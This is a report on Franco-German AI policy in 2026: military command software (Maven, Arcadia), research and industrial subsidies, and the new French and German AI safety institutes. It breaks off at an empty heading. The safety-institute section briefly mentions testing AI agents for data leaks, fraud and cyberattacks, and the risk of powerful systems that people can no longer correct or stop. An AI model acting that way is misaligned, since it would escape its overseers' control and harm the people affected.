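Modern armies collect more data than their staffs can read. Command software is supposed to turn it into one current picture that a commander can act on. Public descriptions of such systems, including Defence Matters' account of Palantir's Maven, suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The software takes in drone video, satellite images, radar data and written reports, and converts them into a common format with a time and place attached.
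2. Image-recognition models search the pictures for objects such as vehicles and mark them.
3. The software compares the reports and merges those that probably concern the same object.
4. It shows the result on a shared map, together with the army's own units, and highlights changes or possible targets.
5. Staff officers check the evidence, compare options and draft orders, sometimes with the help of a language model. The commander decides.

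Merging reports is hard because several may describe the same object. Suppose a drone films a lorry near a bridge at 10:02, a radar detects movement there at 10:03, and a soldier reports a lorry at 10:05. A tired staff might count three vehicles where good software would recognise one. But if there were two lorries and the software merged them into one, the commander might never learn of the mistake. Whoever sets the rules for merging has some influence over what a commander believes, which is one reason governments care who supplies the software.

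According to Thales' *L'IA pour les centres de commandements & contrôle* (2026), French doctrine treats command, from analysing a situation to issuing orders and judging the results, as a responsibility that the armed forces give to a person. Software can help at each stage but cannot hold the responsibility. In practice, an officer who receives dozens of suggestions an hour has little time to question any of them.

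The defence council did not define data-centric security, but in NATO usage it means protecting each piece of data as well as the network that holds it. On a traditional military network, the main barrier is at the edge, so someone who gets inside can often read a great deal. With data-centric security, software labels each file or paragraph with its classification and permitted readers. It also encrypts the content, makes any change to the label detectable, and checks the reader's identity and clearance every time someone opens the file.

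For example, a German unit might share a report that contains a satellite image and a paragraph on how Germany obtained it. A Polish officer with the right clearance could see the image but not the paragraph. This would make it much easier for allies to use the same cloud. Labels and encryption would protect the data from unauthorised readers, but the allies would still depend on the supplier to maintain its software.

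### Maven and NATO

The American defence department started Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in drone video automatically. Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of that project and now also supports planning and target selection. NATO bought its own version in March 2025, about six months after setting out its requirements, and did not publish the price. Staff began training on it that August. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes the system as the alliance's first AI-enabled command software.

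Maven has been used in more combat than any competing system from an EU country. Ukraine uses it widely, and the Pentagon has adopted it as its core military software and used it in this year's war with Iran, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a November 2026 Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post.

Maven is also becoming harder to replace. In June the American colonel who runs NATO's Maven task force said his team had already connected it to more than ten other NATO systems. Each connection makes Maven more useful and adds to the work of switching to another system. Even if France and Germany both adopt European software at home, their officers in NATO headquarters will keep working with pictures from Maven.

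### How France developed and tested Arcadia

General Benoît Desmeulles, commander of the French 1st Army Corps, announced in April 2026 that France was working on "a sovereign system that will essentially be the equivalent of Maven", according to C4ISRNet's *France readies AI powered combat data management similar to US Maven* (2026). In June, General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, gave journalists more details about the system, by then called Arcadia.

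Mistral AI, Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI work on Arcadia with the army. Safran.AI, which analyses satellite and aerial images, was an independent company called Preligens until the aircraft engine maker Safran bought it in 2024 (RSIS, 2026). The army has also built some parts itself, including Berthier, a language model for staff officers. *France prepares Ukraine-inspired 'kill web' for battlefield awareness* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that a planned network linking sensors with artillery will also become part of Arcadia.

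Arcadia builds on Artemis, an older defence ministry project for processing very large amounts of data. Artemis suffered years of delays and political embarrassment, according to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*. Those delays are a good reason to treat Arcadia's timetable with some caution.

The army first used Arcadia in two exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, which could show whether a staff can work with the system during manoeuvres. From 8 to 26 June 2026, the army took it to Poland for NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, where engineers from many countries connect their systems, exchange messages and record whether the right information arrives. For instance, if Arcadia reports the position of a French battalion, a Polish system should show the battalion in the same place.

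Before the trial, *NATO drills* (Rommen, 2026) presented Arcadia as a European response to Maven. The exercise could only partly test this claim, because a system may exchange messages perfectly and still analyse data poorly.

Justel said that Maven had not integrated Federated Mission Networking, a set of common NATO rules that should let different armies connect their networks at the start of an operation. He said that the French had designed Arcadia to follow these rules. Palantir answered that Maven was "compliant with the principles" of the rules and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. A spokesman for NATO's military headquarters said that Maven was compatible with other systems and that countries were free to choose their own.

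These statements conflict less than they seem to. In June, Maven was already exchanging data with other NATO systems but did not yet have its final certificate. Arcadia was designed to comply, and France was about to test whether it did.

The French defence ministry invited journalists to a briefing on 9 July where Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, head of its digital strategy division, would review the exercise. In the invitation, the ministry wrote only that France had been able to test Arcadia during the exercise (Ministère des Armées, 2026). Detailed results do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check how many systems Arcadia connected to or where it failed.

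French officials have given several dates for Arcadia. Desmeulles expected a version within months and its use in exercises in September 2027. Alexandre Lahousse, the deputy head of the French procurement agency, told Reuters in November that an operational version should be ready for use in the field by mid-2027. Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, reported after a press presentation on 29 September that Arcadia would not enter service before the end of 2027. These dates are compatible if the army receives a first version in the summer, tests it in the autumn and approves it for regular use afterwards, but that schedule leaves little room for delay.

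### Moves away from Palantir

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, announced in June 2026 that it would replace Palantir's software with ArgonOS, from the French company ChapsVision. It had renewed Palantir's contract only six months earlier, The Next Web reported. Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* (2026) attributes the decision to the US government's restriction on AI access that month. That explanation is probably too simple, because The Wald Brief had already reported in May that French intelligence services had chosen ArgonOS. The restriction may have affected the timing of the announcement, and it made the decision easier to defend.

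Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, seems to have made the same choice. *Germany's spy agency picks French AI firm over Palantir* (Schlung, 2026) reported it on 15 May. DW attributed the story to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and two public broadcasters, and said that neither the BfV nor ChapsVision had confirmed it.

These decisions concern a different kind of work from Arcadia's. An intelligence analyst searches for links between people, phone numbers, payments and journeys, often over months, while a military staff needs an accurate picture within minutes, even when the enemy is jamming its radios. If ArgonOS does well at the DGSI, that will be some evidence that ChapsVision can handle sensitive data, but little evidence that it could run a battle.

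The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have also excluded Palantir from the procurement of their defence cloud. Digital Today reported in April that Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads their cyber branch, objected to outside staff, particularly people linked to Palantir, helping to run the system. He found it hard to imagine giving a private American company access to Germany's national databases, though he did not dispute the software's performance. The Bundeswehr already uses results that NATO and some allies produce with Maven. Daum therefore distinguishes between receiving Maven's results and giving Palantir access to Germany's own data.

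Two senior NATO commanders doubt that Europe has anything as good as Palantir's software. Admiral Pierre Vandier told Politico in May that there was no European alternative to Palantir. He is French and leads the NATO command that modernises the alliance's forces, so loyalty to the United States is unlikely to explain his view. General Alexus Grynkewich, the American who commands NATO's operations, told Reuters he had yet to find another system that could combine such varied data so flexibly. His headquarters uses Maven every day, so he knows the system well but also has a stake in the purchase.

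Palantir said it "welcomes the opportunity to integrate with Arcadia, or any other national ...". But its chief executive, Alex Karp, told the German newspaper *Bild* in June that Germany's refusal to consider Palantir amounted to "conversations about witchcraft", because the software had proved itself on every serious battlefield. Oren (2026) reports in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* that by 1 December Karp was accusing European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology.

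Karp is right that an army takes a risk if it gives up proven software for something less mature, and soldiers would bear that risk first. But his reply does not address Daum's concern. Palantir would have a better answer if it could show that German staff can run, inspect and repair the system without the company's employees, and that the system would keep working if Washington ordered the company to stop.

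### Berlin's objections

The dispute between the two governments became public on 3 September, when Chris Lunday and Laura Kayali reported in Politico on internal German government notes. According to TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, a summary written without seeing the notes, German officials worried that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones. They pointed out that all its data and technology came from French defence companies, listing Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus.

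The officials also wanted to protect a German project, writing that any involvement with Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts to build a sovereign data-integration platform". Little about this platform is public. They accepted that Germany would have to exchange information with the French so that whatever it builds can work alongside Arcadia.

The fear is reasonable even between close allies. If the source code, the engineers and the export licences are all in France, a French government could delay an update or refuse to let Germany pass the system on to a third country. France has had the same problem with Germany, which held up French and British sales of weapons with German parts when it stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018. The French state is also a large shareholder in Thales and Safran, so in a dispute over price or access Germany might have to negotiate with the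 French government as well as with a company.

Germany's motives are probably mixed, because a national platform also brings contracts to German companies. Critics have long accused Germany of favouring its own arms industry, and German officials tend to see French talk of European sovereignty as a way to promote French firms. The collapse of the joint fighter jet project in June renewed both suspicions.

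The German notes also report that France lost €3.3 million in grants that the European Commission had set aside for Arcadia. The Commission had concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for a European Defence Project of Common Interest, a label the EU gives to defence projects that member states develop together. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the IPCEI procedure for civil industry. France tried to keep the money and failed, but the Commission said France could apply again once the project was more mature.

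La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) gives a reason that supports the German complaint. The shortlisted projects brought together around ten manufacturers from several countries, while Arcadia was, for the time being, "too typically French". Losing €3.3 million matters little to France in a programme that La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) puts at several billion euros. The label would have mattered more, because it would have let France offer Arcadia to its neighbours as a European project.

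### The French case

France's most practical argument is that Arcadia already exists. Soldiers have used it in two large exercises, and engineers have connected it to other countries' systems. Germany was still comparing suppliers for its own platform in November. If both governments think Europe needs an alternative soon, it makes sense to start with the system that is furthest along and change what Germany dislikes.

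Catherine Vautrin, the French armed forces minister, told the French Senate in June that her ministry fully supported Arcadia. She described it as a sovereign, interoperable alternative to Maven that would meet NATO standards. If Arcadia does meet those standards, Germany could benefit from it without adopting it, because German software that follows the same standards could exchange data with it.

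France also believes there is demand for a European system. Justel said other European armies had told him they chose Maven because there was no alternative, and would take a European system if someone built one. He did not name them, and their interest may weaken once the system has a price. Still, the argument about scale is a good one. The Dutch armaments minister, Derk Boswijk, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge about AI and military decisions but that it is "very fragmented, and that is the problem". A separate German platform adds to that fragmentation.

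The German description of the suppliers is also somewhat unfair. Airbus's defence headquarters are near Munich, and the German state owns almost 11 percent of the group, about as much as France does. Lahousse said Arcadia would have several suppliers. According to La Lettre, the French forces want to open up the programme, and the companies competing for contracts include Systematic, a Danish firm whose command software many NATO armies already use. If Systematic or another foreign firm wins an important part, the claim that everything comes from France will no longer be true.

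Germany has not consistently rejected French software. The BfV reportedly chose a French product, and in April the Bundeswehr's three candidates for its project were the German companies Almato and Orcrist and the French company ChapsVision. So German officials can't be objecting to French technology as such. They seem to want to compare several suppliers and choose one themselves, and to avoid joining a system that the French armed forces have designed for their own needs. France could meet much of that concern by giving Germany access to the source code, the right to have German companies modify it, and a say in what the engineers develop next. The public accounts do not mention such an offer.

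General Fabien Mandon, the French chief of defence staff, said in October that control over data would be central to sovereignty and that France could rely on neither China nor the United States for it, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026). Full independence is not yet possible, however. RSIS illustrated how hardware limits French sovereignty with the example of Asgard, the French armed forces' AI supercomputer, which runs on processors from the American company Nvidia. A German platform would need similar chips, so this dependence doesn't favour either country's system, but it weakens any claim that either one would be free of American suppliers.

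### What has happened since September

Arcadia was on the agenda for talks between Chancellor Friedrich Merz and defence minister Boris Pistorius in the week after Politico's report. Since then, France and Germany have each moved ahead with their own system.

In mid-September Thales presented HexaForce, an AI command system for NATO and its members. *Thales lance HexaForce, remarquable système d'IA militaire* (Boero, 2026) described it as already tested. La Lettre reported in October that Thales had built a competitor to Maven in five months and planned to bid for every layer of Arcadia. If Thales wins most of the contracts, Arcadia may be ready sooner, but the French government will find it harder to answer Germany's complaint about French suppliers. A wider choice of suppliers would help answer that complaint, but engineers would have more parts to fit together before mid-2027.

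Germany wants to start using its own platform in 2027 as well. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the shortlist was down to a handful of products, none of them Palantir's. The source thought that none would match Palantir's capabilities, but that they would be good enough, keep national data under German control and meet about 80 percent of the forces' needs within a year.

That figure is one anonymous person's estimate, and its significance depends on what the missing fifth contains. The Bundeswehr can wait for conveniences such as smoother menus or faster reports. But if the missing fifth is the ability to merge data from many allies' sensors, German commanders would need it from the first day of a war and would have to turn to NATO's Maven. The comparison may also change quickly, because Palantir will improve its product during that year too.

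In November Helsing, a defence AI company from Munich, presented military intelligence software called Clarity. The company said it could deliver a first version to the German brigade in Lithuania within a few months, according to InternetUA. That brigade would probably be among the first German units to fight if Russia attacked, so it needs such software more urgently than most. Clarity may be the sort of product the leaders meant by "comparable German solutions", although neither government has named any.

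### Who carries the pledge, and the standard for combat aircraft

By default, the two countries' armaments chiefs are responsible for examining the backbone through their new dialogue. France and Germany take turns hosting the dialogue, which is part of the Franco-German Armament and Innovation Committee.

The dialogue's membership may complicate the task, because the French participant heads the agency that is buying Arcadia and the German participant represents a ministry that is choosing a different platform. Both know the subject well, but each will have a programme to defend. An independent technical comparison, with both systems processing the same exercise data, would give them firmer evidence to discuss.

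The same two officials will oversee a firmer promise, the European collaborative combat standard. France and Germany "will define" this standard so that all European fighters and their accompanying drones can work together. They plan an open, modular design with shared interfaces, so companies can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. A French pilot might then be able to receive a picture from a German drone, or send the drone to look at something, without either country revealing how its aircraft works inside. Engineers would have to agree on message formats, encryption and who may give a drone which orders. The companies that argued over the abandoned joint fighter jet will have to share some technical information, though much less than a common aircraft would have required.

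No money has been set aside for the common backbone. The only known sums, the refused €3.3 million and La Lettre's estimate of several billion euros, are for Arcadia and would pay for a French programme even if Germany never joined. France plans to award at least some of the Arcadia contracts by the end of 2026. Both countries may well have signed with their own suppliers by the time the two armament chiefs have studied a common backbone. The main question left would then be how to connect the two systems.

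## Industrial AI, joint research and the innovation agencies

Outside defence, the French and German governments mainly want AI research to reach companies. They support a joint research centre, plan joint contests for ambitious inventions, and want to subsidise industrial AI, meaning AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other businesses. The subsidies involve by far the most money, and the European Commission still has to approve the largest grants.

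### The research plan and the new AI centre

On 17 July the two research ministers signed a Joint Research Action Plan that makes AI, fusion and batteries the priorities for new measures. Quantum technology and breakthrough innovation are also important parts of the plan, according to the German ministry's announcement, reprinted by Silicon Saxony. All five subjects already had their own project or paper, so the plan seems mainly to bring existing work together.

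The main AI project is a Franco-German centre. The research institutes DFKI and Inria signed the agreement to found it on 18 June 2026 at VivaTech, a month before the Brühl meeting. They have worked in mixed teams since 2020. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Working Together for Applied AI* describes two of their current projects, one on translation to and from German and French sign language, and one on brain-computer interfaces that work reliably outside the laboratory. These projects could help disabled people but are unlikely to do much for carmakers or mechanical engineering firms.

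The centre is meant to bring the research closer to industry. Its core is a "Project Factory", in which researchers from both countries turn joint projects into prototypes and software. Companies can join these projects directly. DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) names manufacturing, health and mobility among the key sectors. The centre will also run summer schools, help researchers move between the two countries, and have a think tank that advises politicians and companies on regulation, ethics and standards. Other universities and institutes can take part.

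DFKI and Inria planned to open offices for the centre at their own locations in both countries from July 2026, and to start the first programmes late in the year. They announced no budget, staff numbers or list of projects with the agreement, so it is hard to judge the claim by DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, that the institutes are "moving beyond mere declarations of intent". The first programmes will be better evidence, especially if companies are willing to pay part of the cost.

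Funding may come more slowly on the German side. DFKI is a non-profit company funded mainly by grants and contracts for individual projects, while Inria gets much of its budget directly from the French state. Inria can therefore assign its own staff to the centre, but DFKI would normally need a project grant first. In Brühl the two cabinets also promised to extend the cooperation to other EU countries. More partners would add talent, but it would probably be wiser to get the bilateral version working first.

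### SPRIND and its staged challenges

The German government founded SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, in Leipzig in 2019. The agency supports ideas that could create a new industry but are too risky for most grant programmes and private investors. A law that took effect in December 2023 gave it more freedom over how it invests and what it pays its staff.

In one of its challenges, SPRIND sets a technical problem and pays several teams to work on it at the same time. After each stage a jury drops some of the teams, and the rest get more money. SPRIND (2026) published these terms for Next Frontier AI, its contest for new approaches to frontier AI:

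| Stage | Teams | Maximum for each team | Maximum for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | Up to 6 | €8 million more | €48 million |
| 3 | Up to 3 | €15.5 million more | €46.5 million |

Funding across the stages totals €124.5 million over 24 months. A team that reaches the end receives €26.5 million, more than twice what it would get if SPRIND divided the money equally among all ten. The four teams that leave after the first stage cost a total of €12 million, so the agency can afford to try some unconventional ideas early. SPRIND takes no shares in the teams' companies.

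This method works best on problems where a jury can see progress within months. The first stage of the AI contest ends in February 2027, about half a year after SPRIND announced the teams. A better idea that takes longer to develop could lose to one that produces an impressive demonstration early.

### The French agency and the joint challenges

France had no equivalent of SPRIND in July 2026. The joint task force on breakthrough innovation had asked for one the month before, and in Brühl the Franco-German Ministerial Council referred to "the upcoming French agency". It is unclear whether France has founded it since.

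France knew the method from PROQCIMA, its defence ministry's quantum computing competition, but it had no civil agency that could choose a problem in any field and quickly pay several teams to solve it.

The innovation roadmap of 17 July provides for joint challenges between SPRIND and the new French agency, but these can't start until France creates the agency. It will also need staff and a place in the French budget, so the first joint challenge could easily slip past the presidential election in spring 2027.

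The two agencies will also have to agree on who pays. If they used the terms in the table, each country paid for its own teams, and the jury sent five German teams and one French team to the second stage, Germany would pay €40 million for that stage and France €8 million. Ministers who disliked this result might press the jury to balance nationalities, and then the best teams would no longer be sure of winning. A common fund would remove that temptation, but one country's taxpayers could pay mostly for the other country's companies.

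SPRIND has already let teams from other European countries enter its challenges, so French researchers may gain less from a joint contest than the announcement suggests. The bigger gains would be French money and better access to French customers.

Winning teams will need much more capital than a challenge provides. In Toulon the governments asked Jörg Kukies and Christian Noyer to study start-up financing, and the two have since delivered their report. In Brühl the cabinets confirmed the launch of a Franco-German network to finance scale-ups, young companies that already have a product and want to grow. Other EU countries can join later.

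### What the executives asked for

The French embassy in Berlin started a dialogue on industrial AI in January 2025. Inria led it with IMT, a group of French engineering schools, and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German organisation for applied research. More than a hundred participants from business and science worked on proposals in workshops. The organisers gave the final report to officials from both economy ministries on 17 April 2026.

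*Franco-German AI Executives’ Dialogue* (Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, 2026) covers five sectors (health, manufacturing, media, energy, and food and farming) and two areas that affect them all, computing infrastructure and regulation. Participants in the dialogue wanted easier access to health data, lower technical costs for smaller manufacturers, and language models built for the energy industry. For the media, they recommended regulating how AI developers use content for training. Some of these wishes conflict, because developers want more material from publishers, who want more control over it.

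The organisers intended the proposals to feed into the planned Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) on AI. Many participants could apply for IPCEI subsidies or work with companies that do. Their report is therefore good evidence of what industry wants, but weaker evidence of where public money would do the most good.

### What the IPCEI on AI would pay for

In Brühl, France and Germany promised to "drive the implementation" of the IPCEI on AI. They also wanted to help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI faster, and to identify flagship uses in important industries, including car manufacturing, that other European countries could copy.

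Supporters of the project see specialised models as an opportunity for Europe. Croatia's digital ministry, MPUDT, argues that industry needs models that go beyond large language models, and that European companies have large amounts of data to train them on. For instance, a model trained on vibration measurements from thousands of machine tools might detect that a part is about to fail.

Few companies want to hand such data to a competitor. This is probably why Germany's funding rules put federated models first among their aims. Federated training usually works like this:

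1. A coordinator sends the same model to several factories.
2. Each factory trains its copy on its own data, which stays on site.
3. The factories send back only the changes to the model's internal numbers.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, sends out the improved model, and starts again.

The final model learns from machine data at every factory without the factories sharing that data with each other. The changes to the model can still reveal something about the data, so companies often need further protection.

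The German rules, BMWE's *Bekanntmachung der Richtlinie zur Förderung von innovativen Vorhaben* (2026), also cover large open-source models for general use, tools for preparing data, energy-efficient training, and software that runs AI partly in the cloud and partly on a company's own machines. Projects should be well past basic research.

### Who pays, and how much

Thirteen states supported the project in November 2024, according to RVO's *Value Chain Description* (2025), and 19 were working on it by June 2026. On 16 September the European Commission welcomed their joint design, which Germany coordinates. Only 11 of the 19 will give state aid to direct participants, the companies at the project's centre, according to *La Comisión acoge con satisfacción el diseño del primer proyecto importante* (European Commission's office in Spain, 2026).

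*Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) puts the project's size at more than €10 billion, without separating public from private money. The German trade blog Xpert.Digital puts Germany's planned budget at over €1 billion. Spain is providing €100 million, according to Table.Media's *IPCEI-AI* (2026). France's contribution is unclear.

These figures suggest that much of the ten billion is the companies' own investment. If all of it were public, the 17 states other than Germany and Spain, which include Latvia, Estonia and Slovenia, would have to contribute almost €9 billion, or more than €500 million each on average. The estimate would change if France or Germany had committed several billion euros by September. Germany is willing to spend more on other technologies. Its contribution to the separate IPCEI on semiconductors is more than €3 billion, according to GTAI's *Germany Selects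 38 Projects for Chipmaking IPCEI* (2026).

The European Union's programme for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI, involves confusingly similar sums. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the programme's total, and *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026) gives the German share.

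| | IPCEI on AI | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research and first industrial use of AI | At least seven very large data centres |
| Total | Over €10 billion, public share unclear | Up to €10 billion from the EU and states, plus a hoped-for €20 billion from investors |
| German money | Over €1 billion | €1 billion |
| Stage | Preparing for Commission approval | Bids due by 12 November 2026 |

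### What still needs approval

The 11 paying states planned to start sending draft files on their direct participants to the Commission in September. As in any IPCEI, they cannot pay these companies until the Commission approves the aid.

Associated partners, the companies with a supporting role, may get money sooner. Germany published its rules for them on 27 July and relies on a general EU exemption, so their grants do not need a separate Commission decision. Guichet.lu's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2026) says that Luxembourg's associated partners also fall outside the package sent to the Commission.

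Germany will pay an associated partner up to €25 million per project, normally for no more than three years. The basic rate is 25 percent of eligible costs. Small companies get 20 percentage points more, and medium-sized companies get 10 more. The rate rises by another 15 points if the partners meet certain conditions on working together or publish their results widely. If a large company and a small one each have €10 million of eligible costs in a joint project that qualifies for the extra 15 points, the large company could receive €4 million and the small one €6 million.

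Even on this faster route, companies are not allowed to begin work until they have the grant, so a slow office in Germany can delay the research.

The larger projects will probably wait much longer. The microelectronics IPCEI took about a year and a half from the first drafts to the Commission's approval in June 2023. At the same pace, direct participants in the AI project would get their answer in spring 2028. The Commission has tried to shorten the process with a support centre, which since April 2025 has helped states prepare their files correctly from the start.

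### Whether 19 countries can spend the money well

Critics of such projects say that subsidies spread over many countries achieve little. Each paying government wants to show results at home, so weak projects can survive because of where they are located. The amounts are also small by the standards of AI. The largest American technology companies together invest more than $400 billion a year, much of it in data centres, or more than ten billion euros every two weeks.

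Delay makes this worse, because a model that was competitive when a company applied could well be out of date by the time the money arrives. An EU envoy said in late November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That deadline is only a rough judgement, but if the Commission takes as long as it did over microelectronics, most of that time will have passed before the first large grant.

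Europe has tried something similar in cloud computing. In December 2023 the Commission approved an IPCEI that allowed seven states, including France and Germany, to provide up to €1.2 billion for cloud and edge technology. In June 2026 the Commission still listed five American companies as the largest cloud providers in the EU (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The cloud projects have not yet changed who leads the market, but many are still running, so it is too early to call them a failure.

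The participating states argue that Europe's skills are scattered and that companies need to combine them across borders. One country may have the machine builders, another the software firm and a third the researchers. A joint project can also produce common data formats and open-source tools that companies in countries outside the 19 states, such as Portugal, can use.

They also have a good practical argument. Nobody has offered France and Germany a single ten-billion-euro European fund for industrial AI, so without the IPCEI the governments would probably run separate national programmes, with more duplication and less contact between the companies. One design shared by 19 countries is an improvement on that.

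Xpert.Digital raises doubts about bureaucracy, but the waiting time is a bigger problem than the administrative cost, which may be modest. In August the German economy ministry sought a contractor to manage a funding programme for industrial AI, at an estimated €42.8 million, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Project sponsorship for the technical and administrative implementation* (2026). If the programme covers Germany's part of the IPCEI, as is likely, administration would take about 4 percent of a billion-euro budget.

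The objection is mostly right for large general-purpose models. Training one takes a great deal of computing power in one place and a team that can decide quickly, so dividing the budget among many small efforts would leave each of them behind. The objection is much weaker for specialised industrial models. A steelworks and a dairy need different data and different engineers, so separate projects make sense, and none of them has to match the spending of an American laboratory. The German rules allow both kinds of model, but the governments would get more from a limited budget by favouring the specialised ones.

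### Data centres

In Brühl, the two cabinets called data centre capacity a prerequisite for Europe's AI ambitions. They promised to encourage investment, connect data centres better to the energy system, use their waste heat, and share experience with planning and permits. They also mentioned cross-border opportunities but named no project or site.

The main difficulty is the price of electricity, which can be two or three times as high in the EU as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. The planned gigafactories are to have at least 100,000 advanced chips each. With cooling, that many chips could realistically draw 150 megawatts around the clock, or about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. At that level, every extra €10 per megawatt-hour would add roughly €13 million to a gigafactory's annual bill.

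France has an advantage here because its nuclear power stations produce more electricity than it needs, and it exported about 90 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024. Germany has more industrial customers but more expensive electricity, and new sites around Frankfurt, its main data centre region, can wait years for a grid connection. It could therefore make sense to train large models in France and keep smaller data centres near German factories, where machines need answers within milliseconds. The states in the AI project are preparing another IPCEI for such smaller, distributed centres, according to the German government's call for proposals in the official gazette, the Bundesanzeiger (2025). German politicians may still prefer a large centre at home, as the €200 million their government added for a gigafactory in August suggests.

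Waste heat is easier to agree on. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. This heat is usually too cool to warm homes directly, but a heat pump can raise its temperature for a district heating network. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as parliament passed it in 2023, required data centres opening from July 2026 to reuse at least a tenth of their energy. Heating buildings this way only works if they are nearby, but the cheapest land and the best grid connections are often far from any town.

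## Cooperation between the AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on their risks. The Franco-German Ministerial Council agreed in Brühl that France's institute, INESIA, and "its German counterpart" would share best practices and exchange knowledge and expertise to build capability. The two countries would also contribute to European efforts in the field. They did not promise joint tests, shared staff or common publications.

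The cabinets probably left the German institute unnamed because it barely existed. The German government had decided to found it less than six weeks earlier and did not announce its launch until 31 August.

France and Germany also issued a joint statement on AI safety and development that day, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). They said that projects were already being developed to advance a shared voice in the global AI market. MLex's summary does not name the projects, but they could include the research centre that DFKI and Inria agreed in June to found and the planned frontier laboratory.

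The two governments wanted this partnership to complement and deepen the work of the EU and the United Nations. Complementing the UN's work should be easy. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which reviews existing research, and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither tests models, so test results from the French and German institutes could give the panel useful evidence. The overlap with the EU is larger, because the European Commission's AI Office also evaluates models.

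### INESIA

The French government set up INESIA on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. It is a network of four existing public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which took part in creating the institute, as ActuIA reported
- Inria
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and product testing
- PEReN, a team of government data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms

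The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise jointly steer the INESIA network. Its tasks are to analyse AI risks to national security, help put AI regulation into practice, and test how well and how reliably models work.

France did not create a new legal entity for INESIA. Its researchers remain employees of their own organisations, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many people or how much money it has. This arrangement let France start quickly with experienced staff. But each of the four bodies also has other duties, and an urgent cyberattack could easily take ANSSI's specialists away from testing models.

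The main published tests that France took part in were international. France was a founding member of a network of AI safety institutes that first met in November 2024, while Germany was represented only through the EU. In 2025 the network published a test of whether two models' safeguards worked equally well in ten languages, including French. It also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run comparable tests in different countries, so the results are a poor guide to how safe any model is.

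### The German institute

Germany's National Security Council, a group of ministers under the chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to found the country's AI safety institute. At a summit in Seoul more than two years earlier, Germany had promised to support such institutes, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues' *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026). Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted the institute to test new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos quickly and to advise the government, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) also lists examining laws for use in a crisis among the institute's tasks.

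Like INESIA, the institute began with staff from existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates electricity and telecommunications, covers other safety questions. According to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), they are also increasingly looking at loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop a powerful system.

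A ministry spokesperson reportedly said in early August that this core team was already working, so whether INESIA had a working German counterpart on 17 July is uncertain. The official launch in Berlin took place without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

The German government calls the institute, now named AISI Deutschland, a "think and do tank" and says it will not regulate anyone. Its scope is less clear. The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cyberattacks in mind, but the digital ministry has since announced a second phase covering more subjects. The ministry also wants the institute to assess the opportunities of AI and pass security findings to companies and civil society.

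Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, argued that the government doesn't know enough about what frontier models can do, but Bitkom wanted the institute to have a narrow research mandate. Other proposals included chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Pralle and colleagues thought the institute should also examine some specialised models, such as one trained on genomes that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A small team can't do all of this well, and cybersecurity is the sensible place to start because the BSI already has the experts.

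On 27 October, the German government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Most outside proposals are for between €60 million and €75 million a year, close to the British institute's £66 million. The proposed amounts are less than a tenth of what Germany has set aside for one AI gigafactory.

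Funding alone might not attract the right people, because German law normally stops a federally funded body from paying its staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggested turning the institute into a state-owned company like SPRIND, which can make exceptions to this rule for compelling reasons and carry up to 30 percent of its annual federal funding into later years. With the same freedoms, the institute could match more job offers and change its research plans within months. Parliament would first have to grant these freedoms by law, because state-owned companies do not get them automatically.

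### How an institute tests a model

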